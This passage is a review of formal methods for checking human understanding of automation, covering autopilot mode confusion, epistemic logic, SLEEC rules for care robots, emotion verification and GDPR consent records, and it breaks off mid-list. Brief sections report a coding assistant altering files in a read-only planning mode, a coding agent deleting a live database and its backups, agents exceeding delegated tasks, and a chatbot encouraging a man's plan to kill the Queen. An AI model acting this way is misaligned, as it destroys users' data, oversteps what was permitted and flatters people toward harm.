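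The pilot modelled so far never forgets anything. To represent a pilot who misremembers, Rushby added an event that can flip her expectation at any moment, and the checker found violations in many places. He then gave the autopilot a light that is on exactly when capture is armed, and had the pilot correct her expectation from the light before every action. He also required the two machines to agree only immediately after the pilot's own actions, when she most needs to predict what will follow. With these changes, the checker found no violations. This result depends on an assumption about the pilot's attention, that she looks at the light every time.

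### Whether a display and a manual are enough

In *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction*, Degani and Heymann (2002) start from the user's task. The analyst lists the differences between modes that matter for the task, then models the machine, the display and what the user has learned about the machine. The user's model can respond only to events that the user causes or sees. The design passes if a user who follows that model can always tell which relevant mode the machine is in and which it will enter next.

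An imaginary car's cruise control has three modes: *off*; *hold*, which keeps a set speed regardless of traffic; and *follow*, which keeps a set speed but brakes for the car in front. The driver must be able to tell the modes apart but doesn't need to know how the engine maintains speed, so the driver's model can leave the engine out.

The comparison may show that the driver's model has the car in follow when it is in hold. The driver's model may also leave out something the car does. For example, pressing the accelerator for a full minute might turn cruise control off, even though the manual never mentions it. Or the model may include something the car doesn't always do. For example, the manual may say that a certain button always switches on follow, when the button does nothing below 30 km/h.

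Rewriting the manual could correct the last two faults. The first might come from a display that does not show enough information, in which case no manual would help.

### When two modes look the same

The logic of knowledge gives a precise way to check whether a display carries enough information. In the definition given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic*, an agent knows a statement if it is true in every world that the agent considers possible given its current information. Halpern and Moses apply this idea to networks of computers in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*. Each agent has a *view* at each moment, and it cannot distinguish two situations in which its view is the same. If $K\varphi$ means "the agent knows that $\varphi$", then

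$$K\varphi \text{ holds in situation } s \iff \varphi \text{ holds in every situation } t \text{ with } \text{view}(t) = \text{view}(s).$$

Suppose the imaginary car shows a green light in both hold and follow, and no light when cruise control is off. Let $\varphi$ be "the car will brake for traffic ahead". In follow, $\varphi$ is true, but the driver does not know it, because she would see the same green light in hold, where $\varphi$ is false. In hold, for the same reason, she does not know that the car won't brake. In both modes she knows that cruise control is on, because the light is green only when it is on.

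The driver may remember which button she pressed, so the definition can count her memories as part of her view. If only the buttons change the mode, a driver with a perfect memory always knows which mode is active. But suppose the car drops from follow to hold when snow covers its radar, and the light stays green. A driver who pressed "follow" an hour ago has the same memories and sees the same light whether or not the car has switched to hold, so she cannot know which mode it is in, however careful or well trained she is.

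This kind of proof can be quite strong because it covers every possible driver. A driver whose view includes the whole history of what they have observed can make the finest distinctions, so if that driver cannot know the mode, neither can one who has forgotten some of the history. But the analyst has to include every cue. If the fan makes a different noise in hold, an attentive driver could tell the modes apart.

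Barshi, Degani and colleagues describe a real design with this problem in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*. Several automated systems on the 737 MAX can move the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail that tips the nose up or down. If the autopilot is pushing the nose down by mistake, pulling back on the control column trips a switch that stops the movement. If a system called MCAS is pushing it down, the switch is disabled and pulling back does not stop the movement. A pilot who doesn't know which system is responsible can't predict what pulling back will do, even though the machine is completely predictable to its designers. The crew of Lion Air flight 610, which crashed in 2018, did not know that MCAS existed.

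Showing the current mode is also not always enough. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) recommends that displays show the current mode, what the system does in it, and when the mode will change. The MD-88 captain's display showed the current mode correctly, but the captain turned the wheel a tenth of a second after the mode changed, too soon for anyone to have read the display and reacted. Advance warning of the change might have helped.

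### Being able to know

In the logic, the imaginary car is easy to repair by making the light turn amber in hold. The driver's view then differs between the two modes, so in follow she now knows that the car will brake. By the definition, she knows this even if she has never learned what the colours mean or is looking at her phone. Halpern and Moses say explicitly that their definition ascribes knowledge to agents who may be unaware of it and have done no computation to obtain it. This is reasonable for someone designing a computer network, who wants to know what information each machine has, but a person who has the information may not have drawn any conclusion from it.

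The logic can therefore prove that a person is *able to know* a fact, meaning that the information available to the person is enough to establish it. *Understanding* also requires the person to notice the information, interpret it correctly and be able to use it. A person who is unable to know the mode can only guess what the machine is doing, so being able to know it is necessary for understanding, but not sufficient. Disclosure and comprehension are related in much the same way in medicine.

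The MD-88 captain could have known that the aircraft would not level off at 5,000 feet, because the window that should have read "ALT" was blank from the moment capture disarmed until after the aircraft had passed that altitude. In the logic, the captain knew throughout this time that capture was off, although in the ordinary sense the captain found out only at 5,000 feet and even then was wrong about the reason.

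The standard logic also makes assumptions that exclude mode confusion. Under *negative introspection*, an agent who does not know a fact always knows that it does not know it. A driver who can't tell hold from follow would therefore realise this and keep a foot near the brake, whereas a confused driver feels sure that the car is in follow. The logic also assumes that agents know every logical consequence of what they know, however long the derivation. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, list this among the likely reasons few researchers have used the logic to describe human operators.

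Ahrenbach (2018), in *Reasoning About Safety-Critical Information Flow Between Pilot and Computer*, drops negative introspection for knowledge, the assumption that someone who doesn't know something knows that they don't know it. He also adds a separate operator for belief, which can be false. He applies this logic to the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 into the Atlantic. Ice probably blocked one of the aircraft's airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched from Normal Law to a mode without certain protections against stalling. The pilot then pulled the nose up aggressively. Ahrenbach concludes that the pilot must have believed the aircraft was still in Normal Law, and that he lacked safety-critical information without realising it.

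The argument infers a belief from an action. It relies on an axiom that pilots do something only if they believe it is safe, and the aggressive climb would have been safe only with the protections on. A proof assistant, software that checks each step of a proof, can confirm that the conclusion follows, but not that the axiom is true. A startled pilot, for example, may pull back on the controls without any belief about the mode. Wang and Pinto describe another formal analysis of the same flight, which concluded that just before the crash the pilots believed none of their displays. The two analyses concern different moments and could both be right, but nobody survived who could confirm either.

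### Where the mental model comes from

Rushby proposed two beliefs that a pilot might plausibly hold, without interviewing pilots. The first is that the climbing mode controls how the aircraft climbs while capture sets the limit. The second is that capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches its altitude or the pilot disarms it. He argues that plausible beliefs are enough because his aim is to find designs that make mistakes more likely. If a sensible person could hold a belief that the autopilot's behaviour will contradict, the designer should know about it, whether or not any particular pilot holds it. Training manuals are another source of beliefs. Rushby suggests writing a manual as a state machine and comparing it with the real system, which would at least show whether a pilot who believed the manual would be right.

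A third source is a theory of how people simplify. Crow, Javaux and Rushby (2000), in *Models and Mechanized Methods that Integrate Human Factors into Automation Design*, assume that pilots forget mode changes they rarely meet. They test this on a surprise that occurred several times in ordinary Airbus A320 flights. The aircraft is descending steeply towards a runway, and the pilots have already entered a higher altitude in case they have to abandon the landing. They extend the flaps too early, which lowers the maximum permitted speed. The aircraft is now over the limit, so the autopilot changes mode to slow down, but because the entered altitude is above the aircraft, it starts to climb. When Crow and colleagues removed this rare mode change from the pilot's model, the checker found the surprise. It found no problem in a second design that stays in the descent mode and descends less steeply,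 a change Airbus had offered its customers. Because Crow and colleagues were reconstructing a known surprise, they knew in advance which mode change to leave out.

Javaux gave seven Airbus instructors and test pilots a questionnaire on the 268 possible mode changes in the A340 autopilot. They rated, from 1 to 4, how important it was for safety that a pilot know each condition for each change. Conditions that averaged below 2.5 could be left out of a "minimal safe" mental model. The experts agreed on some mode changes but differed widely on others, much as the physicians in Marson's studies differed over which patients were competent. The ratings also concern what pilots ought to know, while model checking requires a description of what they do know, which may be less.

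The best evidence on what pilots know comes from Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*. They gave airline pilots written descriptions of surprising autopilot behaviour and asked what could have caused it. In one scenario, which closely resembles the MD-88 case, the pilot enters a new altitude just as the autopilot begins to capture the previous one, and the aircraft fails to level off. Of the 89 pilots with usable answers, 49% gave only correct explanations, 42% gave no correct ones, and the rest gave a mixture. Across the five scenarios, the share who gave only correct explanations ranged from 21% to 83%. More experienced pilots did no better, and fewer than 5% of the pilots rated their knowledge of automation as small.

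These figures suggest that Rushby was right to worry about altitude capture. They do not show that 42% of pilots hold the mental model he wrote down, because a pilot can fail to explain an event for many reasons. They also do not show that the other pilots would have avoided the mistake, because Mauro and colleagues told the pilots in their study that something surprising had happened, and the MD-88 captain had no such hint. Asking pilots to predict what the autopilot will do next would be a closer test, and researchers now test users of AI systems this way.

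How much this matters depends on how designers use the results. If the checker finds a violation, they have a specific sequence of events to examine, and the mental model only has to be plausible. If the checker finds no violation, it has shown that pilots who hold this particular model and act on it will not be surprised. To conclude that real pilots won't be confused, someone would have to show that they hold the model. Model checking doesn't reduce the measurement gap, and the variable for the pilot's expectation is an even poorer proxy than a quiz score, because the analyst chooses its value instead of deriving it from something the pilot said or did. Robots that use sensors to detect signs of distress or assent at least measure something about the person. Barshi and colleagues note that a pilot's model can decay with lack of practice and break down under stress, so a model that fits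 pilots in a classroom may not fit them in an emergency.

### Cars and coding assistants

Drivers now face similar problems. Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, searched for mode changes that a car does not communicate properly to its driver. They found 52 that violated at least one of their conditions for a clear interface. Another 23 results came from ambiguity in the specification itself, which meant that two manufacturers could follow it and build cars that behave differently. A driver who switched from one car to the other would still be using a mental model that was correct for the first.

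More recent work estimates drivers' states from data. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, had 16 people drive in a simulator, recorded when they relied on the automation, and asked them at intervals about their trust, perceived risk and mental workload. They fitted a separate 12-parameter model to each person, which needs as little as eight minutes of driving data. The model fitted several participants well. This approach doesn't depend on a mental model invented by an analyst, but it does rely on drivers' own reports. Trusting a car is also different from knowing which mode it is in, since a driver may trust the car because she believes, perhaps wrongly, that it is in follow mode.

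AI assistants have modes as well. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) describes a user who put the coding assistant Claude Code into its planning mode as a precaution before starting on a new feature. The user expected this mode to be read-only, but then saw the assistant alter files and try to run commands. Unlike the MD-88 captain, who was wrong about which mode was active, this user may have known the mode but misunderstood what it guaranteed. If separate software blocks every change to files in planning mode, a developer can write that software as a state machine and check it as Rushby did. If the mode is only an instruction that the language model usually follows, the state machine would describe only what the developer intended, so a proof about it would not show what the assistant will do.

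Speed is another difficulty. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) cites a coding agent that deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. Even if a display had shown exactly what the agent was doing, so that the user counted as knowing it in the logic, the user would have had almost no time to stop it. The same paper describes agents that go beyond what the user understood they had delegated. That understanding is harder to model than a pilot's beliefs about capture, because a delegated task has no short list of modes. Someone who asks an agent to "sort out my travel" may never have considered whether it can cancel a hotel booking, and an analyst who gives the user's model a value for that would be inventing a belief the user does not have.

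## Rules for care robots that mention assent and distress

A care robot, unlike an autopilot, can ask people what they want and listen to the answer. Researchers have written rules for such robots that refer directly to a user's assent or distress, and software to check the rules. Much of this work uses SLEEC, a small language for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. Its rules read almost like English because lawyers, doctors and ethicists have to be able to write them.

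### How a SLEEC rule works

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes events from measures. An *event* happens at a particular instant, such as a smoke alarm going off or the robot placing a call. A *measure* is a value that the robot can look up whenever it needs to, such as whether the user is busy. Event names begin with a capital letter and measure names with a lowercase one. The rules represent states of mind with measures such as humanAssents, which is true when the robot's software reports that the user agrees.

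A rule requires a response *when* an event happens, often *within* a time limit. The word *unless* introduces an exception, or *defeater*, which cancels the response or replaces it.

The standard example concerns curtains. A robot should open the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed, in which case it refuses and explains why. Researchers later added a second exception, under which the robot opens the curtains after all if the user is highly distressed. With names made up for the events and measures, the rule looks like this:

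```
when CurtainRequest then OpenCurtains
  unless userUndressed then RefuseAndExplain
  unless userHighlyDistressed then OpenCurtains
```

The word "unless" can make a rule ambiguous. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) replaces it with a chain of conditions. If the user is dressed, the robot opens the curtains. Otherwise, if the user is not highly distressed, it leaves them closed. Otherwise, it opens them. On this reading, the robot considers distress only if the user is undressed.

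This makes no difference for the curtains, because they open anyway when the user is dressed, but it can matter elsewhere. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) uses the same reading for a robot that coaches diabetes patients through exercises. When a patient stops exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise, with three exceptions. If the patient did too few repetitions, the robot encourages them. If it has already encouraged them, it asks what they would like to do. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. Each exception counts only if all the earlier ones apply, so a patient who completes every repetition but hurts a knee on the last one would see the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to avoid needless interruptions,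 and they leave severe problems to the robot's ordinary control software. Calinescu and colleagues appear to use a different convention, in which the last exception that is true takes effect regardless of the others, so the robot would alert a nurse about the knee.

### A fall and a smoke alarm

Calinescu and colleagues show how rules can be checked, using a robot from the ALMI project, which built a prototype to help people with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. The robot helps its user cook pasta and calls for help in an emergency. To respect the user's autonomy, the designers needed an observable proxy for it and chose assent, which the robot detects by voice recognition.

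Rule R2 covers fires:

- when SmokeDetectorAlarm then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes

Rule R3 covers falls. Its basic part is:

- when HumanOnFloor then CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes

R3 also has an exception for users who do not want help:

- unless (not humanAssents) then not CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes

In the exception, the time limit is the length of a ban. (Calinescu and colleagues give it as four minutes in their table of rules but as three in their text.)

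Each rule is reasonable by itself, but R2 and R3 conflict if the user falls, refuses help, and a minute later the smoke alarm goes off. R2 requires a call by the third minute after the fall, while R3 forbids any call until the fourth, so no robot could obey both. A model checker finds such conflicts by comparing the rules in pairs.

How often the conflict arises depends on the length of the ban. If the alarm sounds $t$ minutes after the fall and the ban lasts $b$ minutes, the robot has to call by minute $t+2$ but may not call before minute $b$. It cannot do both if

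$$t + 2 \le b.$$

Any alarm in the first two minutes of a four-minute ban causes a conflict. Shortening the ban to one minute prevents any conflict, because the robot always has at least a minute left to call.

Calinescu and colleagues therefore suggest shortening the ban to one minute. This makes the rules consistent but weakens the protection the exception was meant to give, because after the first minute the rules no longer stop the robot from calling an ambulance for someone who has clearly said no. A designer could instead keep the longer ban and let a smoke alarm override it, which would resolve the conflict without affecting users who refuse help when there is no fire.

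### The person who cannot answer

R3 has a worse fault that doesn't depend on any other rule. An unconscious user cannot assent, so humanAssents is false and R3 forbids the robot to call for help, just as it would if the user had refused.

A second tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, can detect this kind of fault because it checks all the rules together against a list of things the robot must remain able to do. It found no possible sequence of events in which the robot obeys R3 and also calls for help for an unresponsive person on the floor. It could find this fault only because someone had stated that the robot should be able to help such a person.

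The repair adds a new measure, userResponsive. The basic part of the rule stays the same, and the exception becomes:

- unless ((not humanAssents) and userResponsive) then not CallEmergencySupport within 1 minute

The robot now needs a way to find out whether the user is responsive. Calinescu and colleagues suggest that it ask "Are you okay?" and use a neural network to check for a response. The two versions of the rule treat a fallen user as follows:

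| User on the floor | humanAssents | userResponsive | Original rule | Repaired rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says yes | True | True | Call within 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |
| Says no | False | True | No call for 4 minutes | No call for 1 minute |
| Is unconscious | False | False | No call for 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |
| Groans but cannot speak | False | Probably true | No call for 4 minutes | No call for 1 minute |

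The last row is not one of Calinescu and colleagues' cases. A person who has had a stroke may react to the question without being able to form a word. If the software counts a groan as a response, the repaired rule handles it as a refusal, so it bans a call for a minute and never requires one afterwards. The designers could add a measure for whether the answer was intelligible, but they would have to think of the case first, as they did with unconsciousness. A user who says "leave me alone" while confused by a head injury may also lack the capacity to refuse, which experienced physicians found hard to agree on even when they had a videotaped interview.

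Faults in the rules themselves are common. Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, asked eight people, including a lawyer, an ethicist, a doctor and a psychologist, to write rules for various systems. They wrote 233 rules, and the tool found 40 problems. It checks for five kinds:

- a rule that nobody can ever trigger without breaking some rule;
- rules that conflict in particular situations, like R2 and R3;
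- a redundant rule, which excludes nothing that the others allow;
- rules so strict that the system cannot do its job;
- rules too weak to prevent a stated harm.

The rule writers had trouble with the tool's reports, which listed the value of every measure at every moment. In the care-robot example, only three of the fifteen measures mattered to the conflict. Kolyakov and colleagues removed the irrelevant measures and tested the new reports on four people. All four resolved problems faster than with the old version. This is weak evidence that the new reports helped, since each person worked on different examples with the two versions and the new version also completed words automatically. Both studies tested people writing rules, and neither included patients whose assent a robot had to recognise.

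### What the proofs cover

Even if the rules are consistent, the robot may not follow them. *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and Cavalcanti, 2025) gives SLEEC a precise mathematical meaning, so that software can check whether a model of a robot follows its rules. The paper applies this to a firefighting drone and a robot that helps people dress.

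Calinescu and colleagues describe such a check on a design for the care robot whose engineers had mistakenly let it finish its current task before dealing with an emergency. They used the original rule R3. The checker returned a *counterexample trace*, a sequence of events that breaks the rule:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Before the fall | The robot tells the user that it is mealtime and goes to fetch ingredients |
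| Fall | The robot detects the user on the floor |
| 3 minutes later | The robot abandons its errand |
| 5 minutes later | The robot reads that the user assents, and calls for help |

The user agrees to the call, but the call comes a minute too late. The repaired rule has the same deadline for a user who assents, so this design would break that rule too. The engineers can change the design and run the check again. Once the model passes, other tools can translate it into program code.

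In the trace, humanAssents is simply true. The checker considers both possible values and verifies that the model responds to each as the rule requires. It does not check whether a real user said yes. Calinescu and colleagues point out that a robot can track its surroundings in many ways, and that the rules do not restrict how it does so. The rules can therefore be used with different sensors, but a robot with very poor speech recognition can still pass.

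The tools can therefore prove that the rules don't conflict and that a model of the robot obeys them, but everyone involved has to assume that humanAssents is true exactly when the user assents. That requires the microphone to pick up the answer, the software to recognise the words, and someone to have decided correctly which words count as agreement. Even then, humanAssents would record only whether the user assented. If a man says "no, I'm fine" because he is embarrassed to be on the floor, a perfect speech recogniser would report only that he refused.

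The code that runs on the robot also has to match the checked rule. Calinescu and colleagues describe a "guardrail", software that monitors the running robot and blocks forbidden actions. As they describe it, the guardrail for the repaired rule prevents a call after a fall unless the user assents or a more urgent event, such as a smoke alarm, takes priority. This description omits userResponsive, so a programmer who followed it literally would again leave unconscious users without help.

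A medical example has similar assumptions and a similar mismatch. Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, write rules for a network of sensors that a patient wears on the body. Full monitoring requires two values to be true, one for whether the system has informed the patient of its purpose and one for whether the patient consents. The first value records disclosure, which does not show that the patient understood. To illustrate a conflict between rules, they describe a high-risk patient who asks for privacy and does not agree to involve anyone else. One rule requires the system to alert a caregiver and another forbids it. They report using LEGOS-SLEEC to find a different conflict. If a patient's consent changes to partial monitoring while the system is tracking her vital signs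 outdoors, one rule requires the tracking to go ahead and another forbids it.

Silva Junior and colleagues also state in English that the system may monitor only the vital signs that the patient has authorised. Their formula for this reads

$$\forall s:\; (\text{consent} = \text{full} \;\wedge\; s \text{ not authorised}) \Rightarrow \text{do not monitor } s.$$

The formula applies only to patients who have given full consent, so it forbids nothing when a patient has agreed to share her heart rate but not her location. Another rule might cover her, but proving that the system satisfies this formula would not show that the system respects her choice.

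### A hundred readings

A small error rate in a measure can matter a great deal if the robot reads it often. Suppose that speech recognition reports assent wrongly 2% of the time, and that the errors are independent. The chance that 100 readings are all correct is $0.98^{100}$, so the chance of at least one error is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\%.$$

To bring this down to 1%, the developer would need an error rate of about one in 10,000. The proof that the robot's model obeys its rules would be the same for either recogniser.

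Calinescu and colleagues note that people may need to renew their consent only every few days or weeks, while a robot updates its sensors many times a second, so developers have to choose how often to refresh each measure. A robot that checks every second whether the user still agrees to be on camera takes 100 readings in under two minutes, while one that asks for assent only after a fall may take years to reach that number. Frequent readings create more opportunities for error, but a robot that takes them rarely may miss when someone changes their mind. Passing a recorded assent from one robot to another creates further chances for it to be wrong or out of date.

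The robot could ask three times and go with the majority. With independent errors, the chance that at least two of the three readings are wrong is

$$3 \times 0.02^2 \times 0.98 + 0.02^3 \approx 0.12\%.$$

This is a large improvement for little effort, but it assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful. Suppose instead that the recogniser gets every answer wrong for 2 users in 100, perhaps because their speech is slurred, and makes no errors for the others. The average error rate is still 2%, but asking again doesn't help those two users. Users of care robots are more likely than most people to have impaired speech, so a developer would need to know the error rate for each kind of user as well as the average.

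The two kinds of error also have different consequences. If the robot classifies a refusal as agreement, an unwanted ambulance arrives, but if it makes the opposite error, a person who asked for help may not get it.

### Distress by degrees

"Highly distressed" is harder to reduce to true or false than assent is. For both conditions in the curtain rule, Assadi and Inverardi use *fuzzy logic*, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1.

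For clothing, the user assigns a number to each kind of garment and sets a threshold for counting as dressed. In one example, a dress counts as 1, trousers as 0.5 and a T-shirt as 0.4, and the threshold is 0.8. A person wearing a T-shirt and trousers scores 0.9 and is therefore dressed. A person in one sock and a hat scores 0.23, which is below the threshold. Only the highest value in each category counts, so extra socks do not raise the score. Using degrees is sensible here because people differ about what they are willing to be seen in, and each user can set the numbers.

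For distress, the robot uses the person's age, blood pressure, body temperature and heart rate. It works out how far each reading is low, medium or high (or, for age, how far the person is young, middle-aged or old). A table then assigns a level of distress to each combination: 0.2 for low, 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for high. Several rows of the table can apply at once, each with a weight $w_i$ equal to the degree of its least well satisfied condition. The final score is the weighted average

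$$D = \frac{\sum_i w_i D_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

If the score is above 0.6, the user counts as highly distressed and the robot opens the curtains. Assadi and Inverardi work through one case in which the score is 0.635.

The 0.6 threshold comes from the shapes of their curves, and they do not compare it with any real person's judgments. If only medium and high rows apply and the high rows have a share $h$ of the weight, the score is $0.5 + 0.3h$, which exceeds 0.6 when $h$ is greater than one third. A person can therefore count as highly distressed even when most of the weight is on the medium rows.

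The physical signs are also doubtful. For a 40-year-old, Assadi and Inverardi classify a heart rate between 90 and 153 beats a minute as medium and only a rate above 180 as fully high. These figures match a common exercise guideline, which estimates a person's maximum heart rate as 220 minus their age and recommends 50% to 85% of it during a workout. A heart rate of 140 is unremarkable for a runner, but a robot using this scale would also rate it as medium in someone lying in bed. Conversely, a fever can raise temperature and heart rate in a calm person.

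Fuzzy logic lets the robot combine partial signs of distress into a score, but the robot must still use that score to decide whether the curtains should be open or closed. Wrongly deciding that they should be open would expose an undressed person to the street. The calculation doesn't show how often this would happen, because Assadi and Inverardi did not test it on anyone.

### Enforcing rules on a running robot

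De Sanctis and colleagues put a separate program, the enforcer, alongside a robot's ordinary software to make sure that the robot follows its rules while it is working. The enforcer receives the current conditions, works out which rules apply and sends the robot any action they require, which overrides what the robot had planned. Because the rules are separate from the rest of the software, a hospital could change them without rebuilding the robot.

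The example robot looks after diabetes patients in a rehabilitation centre under nine main and supplementary rules. Under one of them, the robot brings the prescribed meal when a patient is ready to eat. If the patient wants something outside the diet, the robot explains why they should keep to it and still brings the prescribed meal. But if the patient's training results allow it, or the patient is "particularly distressed", the robot brings a different dish that the diet permits. The robot considers the second exception only if the first applies, so distress makes no difference to a patient who has not asked for other food.

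De Sanctis and colleagues tested the enforcer on 750 cases, each with randomly chosen values for the conditions. It selected the correct action in all 750, taking 76 milliseconds on average. If the cases are representative of the combinations that can arise, an error rate above about 0.4% would be unlikely to produce that result. The test is good evidence that the enforcer applies the rules correctly and fast enough for a conversation.

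However, the test program supplied the conditions itself instead of relying on the robot's sensors, so the simulated patient counted as distressed whenever the program set "particularly distressed" to true. De Sanctis and colleagues list the robot's capabilities, including a smartwatch that reports the patient's heart rate and glucose, but they list no way to detect distress. They also demonstrated the exercise rule on a real humanoid robot, although that prototype does not yet implement time limits.

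The human evidence consists of interviews with four academics who had published on SLEEC. They judged whether the rules were clear, correct and complete, and improved several. One change concerned a rule that stops the robot from sharing medical data without consent. Two of the experts thought this rule protected the patient's autonomy, another regarded it as a legal requirement, and De Sanctis and colleagues adopted the legal reading. Interviews like these can help validate the wording of a rule, but researchers would have to study patients to find out whether the robot would recognise a distressed patient or whether a different dish would comfort one.

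### Proving that emotions do not change for the worse

*Human Emotion Verification by Action Languages via Answer Set Programming* (Brännström and Nieves, 2026) applies formal verification to a person's emotions. It describes the person's emotional state and how each action of a software agent changes it. A solver then searches for sequences of actions that lead to a chosen state without any forbidden change on the way.

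They take their description of emotions from *appraisal theory*, which holds that emotions arise from how people assess their situation. Four assessments matter:

- how important the situation is to the person's needs (low, undecided or high);
- how attainable the person's goals are (low, undecided or high);
- who or what is responsible (oneself, someone else, the environment or undecided);
- how much control the person has (low, undecided or high).

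This gives $3 \times 3 \times 4 \times 3 = 108$ possible states, and sixteen of them have names. In anger, for instance, importance is high, attainability is low, someone else is responsible and control is high.

A new kind of rule, "forbids to cause", states that if certain values hold now, certain others must not hold at the next step. Brännström and Nieves use such rules to express theories of how people should regulate their emotions. The *hedonic* theory aims at more positive and less negative emotion. The *utilitarian* theory accepts unpleasant emotions that are useful in the long run, such as frustration that motivates someone to try harder. For the hedonic theory, they aim to guarantee that at every step

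$$\text{importance} \le \text{attainability}.$$

A property like this, which stays true at every step if it is true at the start, is called an *invariant*. This one rules out sadness, in which importance is high and attainability is low. But it permits shame, disgust, guilt (in which both are high), and the state that Brännström and Nieves label "distress" (in which both are low). A developer therefore could not rely on it to implement "never leave the user distressed".

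The proof that the rules preserve the invariant also has a gap. One printed rule forbids low attainability at the next step if importance is high now, but no printed rule prevents importance from rising. A person in the "distress" state could therefore move to high importance with attainability still low, which is sadness and breaks the invariant. The constraints that Brännström and Nieves list for the solver block this move because they reverse the rule, so that if attainability is low now, importance cannot be high at the next step. The printed rules are also too strict, because together they forbid every value of attainability after high importance and so leave no legal next step.

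Brännström and Nieves tested the system on every pairing of the sixteen named emotions as start and goal, once under each theory, for 512 runs. Under the hedonic rules, the solver could reach hope, joy, relief, liking, pride and guilt from any starting point, but could not reach anger from any. Brännström and Nieves regard this as consistent with earlier psychological findings, but they built the rules from those same theories, so the agreement mainly shows that they encoded the theories much as they intended. The runs involved no people, and they call for evaluation with real users.

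Brännström and Nieves also analyse a real conversation between a chatbot and a man who later received a nine-year sentence for attempting to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. The two had exchanged thousands of messages. When he wrote that he thought killing the Queen was his purpose, the chatbot replied, "That's very wise." In their analysis, its encouragement takes him from guilt to pride and later from hope to joy. All three of the chatbot's replies in the excerpt satisfy the hedonic invariant, so it would have passed a check that it never made its user feel worse. The replies violate the utilitarian rules, however, and Brännström and Nieves suggest that looking for replies that satisfy the invariant but violate these rules could help to identify dangerous flattery.

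The idea is reasonable, but one conversation cannot show whether the pattern separates dangerous flattery from ordinary kindness. Brännström and Nieves also chose the man's starting state and the effect of each message, much as Rushby chose what his pilot expected. To use the method in a live conversation, a developer would need software that estimates all four assessments from what a person writes, and the proof would apply only to those estimates.

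## Consent records and approval prompts for AI agents

A care robot has to interpret a voice or a heart rate, but most software asks for consent with a button and stores the click. A computer can read a stored click without error, so the main question is what the click shows about the person. Under the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, consent to the use of personal data must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. An organisation that relies on consent must be able to demonstrate that the person gave it.

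### What a log can show about each condition

The European Data Protection Board brings together Europe's privacy regulators. Its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) suggest that an organisation collecting consent through a website keep information on the session in which the person agreed, a description of the consent procedure at the time, and a copy of the information shown on the screen. The organisation has to prove that a particular person consented, so showing that the website was correctly configured is not enough.

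With such a log and the screen design, an auditor can answer most questions about whether consent was *unambiguous* without knowing what the person was thinking. Unambiguous consent requires a clear affirmative act, such as ticking an empty box. The EDPB would also accept moving a phone in a figure of eight, provided it is clear what the gesture means. Pre-ticked boxes, silence and scrolling do not count.

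Consent is *specific* if the person can choose separately about each purpose and the request describes each purpose precisely. For example, subscribers who let a cable company use their viewing habits to suggest films have not agreed to targeted advertising by other companies. Auditors can judge this condition from stored text, without asking the people who gave consent. Santos, Rossi and colleagues (2021), in *Cookie Banners, What's the Purpose?*, annotated around 400 cookie banners by hand and found that 61% gave vague purposes, such as "user experience enhancement". They also found that 30% described cookies in a positive light, which they count as a breach of the requirements that consent be free and informed, though auditors cannot tell from the text alone how many visitors the wording swayed.

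For consent to be *informed*, the organisation must at least tell people who it is, what data it will collect and why, and that they can withdraw. A log can show that this information was on the screen, but not that anyone understood it. Hospital consent forms have the same limitation. The EDPB describes a company that shows its wording to a representative panel of customers, asks them in a questionnaire what they understood, and revises it until the panels find it clear. This is a sensible way to validate the wording, but panel members have agreed to read it, so the results apply less well to customers who click without reading.

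The condition that consent be *freely given* is the hardest to check, because it depends on what would have happened if the person had refused and on what the person expected to happen. Some violations are visible in the design, as in the EDPB's example of a photo-editing app that works only for users who agree to location tracking and targeted advertising. Others depend on what people believe. In an example from the European Commission, an online film service collects the data it needs for a contract and also asks about customers' sexual orientation or political beliefs. If customers think they have to answer to get the films, their consent is not free, but the record is the same as it would be if they knew the question was optional.

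Later events can also reveal that consent was invalid from the start. In another of the EDPB's examples, a lifestyle app asks to use the phone's motion sensor, which it does not need. A user agrees, later withdraws her consent, and finds that the app now works only partly. The EDPB concludes that her consent was never valid and that the company must delete the data, even though the original log might have shown no problem.

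### A life cycle for consent

The time of a click does not determine what an organisation may do next, or for how long. Apeiron and colleagues, who hold that consent requires both a mental state and an outward act, represent each consent as a list of five items:

$$\langle G, R, N, g_R, t \rangle$$

Here $G$ is the giver, $R$ is the receiver, $t$ is the action that needs consent, and $g_R$ is the receiver's stated goal. $N$ is the set of terms, which normally includes permission to perform the action under certain conditions and the receiver's commitment to achieve the stated goal. The parties can add other terms. For example, someone who lends a friend a car to move house might forbid parking it on a particular street. If any of the five items changes, the old consent does not cover the new arrangement.

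A consent is always in one of seven states:

- *negotiating*, while the parties discuss the terms;
- *deferred*, if they fail to agree;
- *active*, once they agree;
- *unrealised*, if the permission expires before the receiver uses it;
- *renegotiate*, if one party withdraws;
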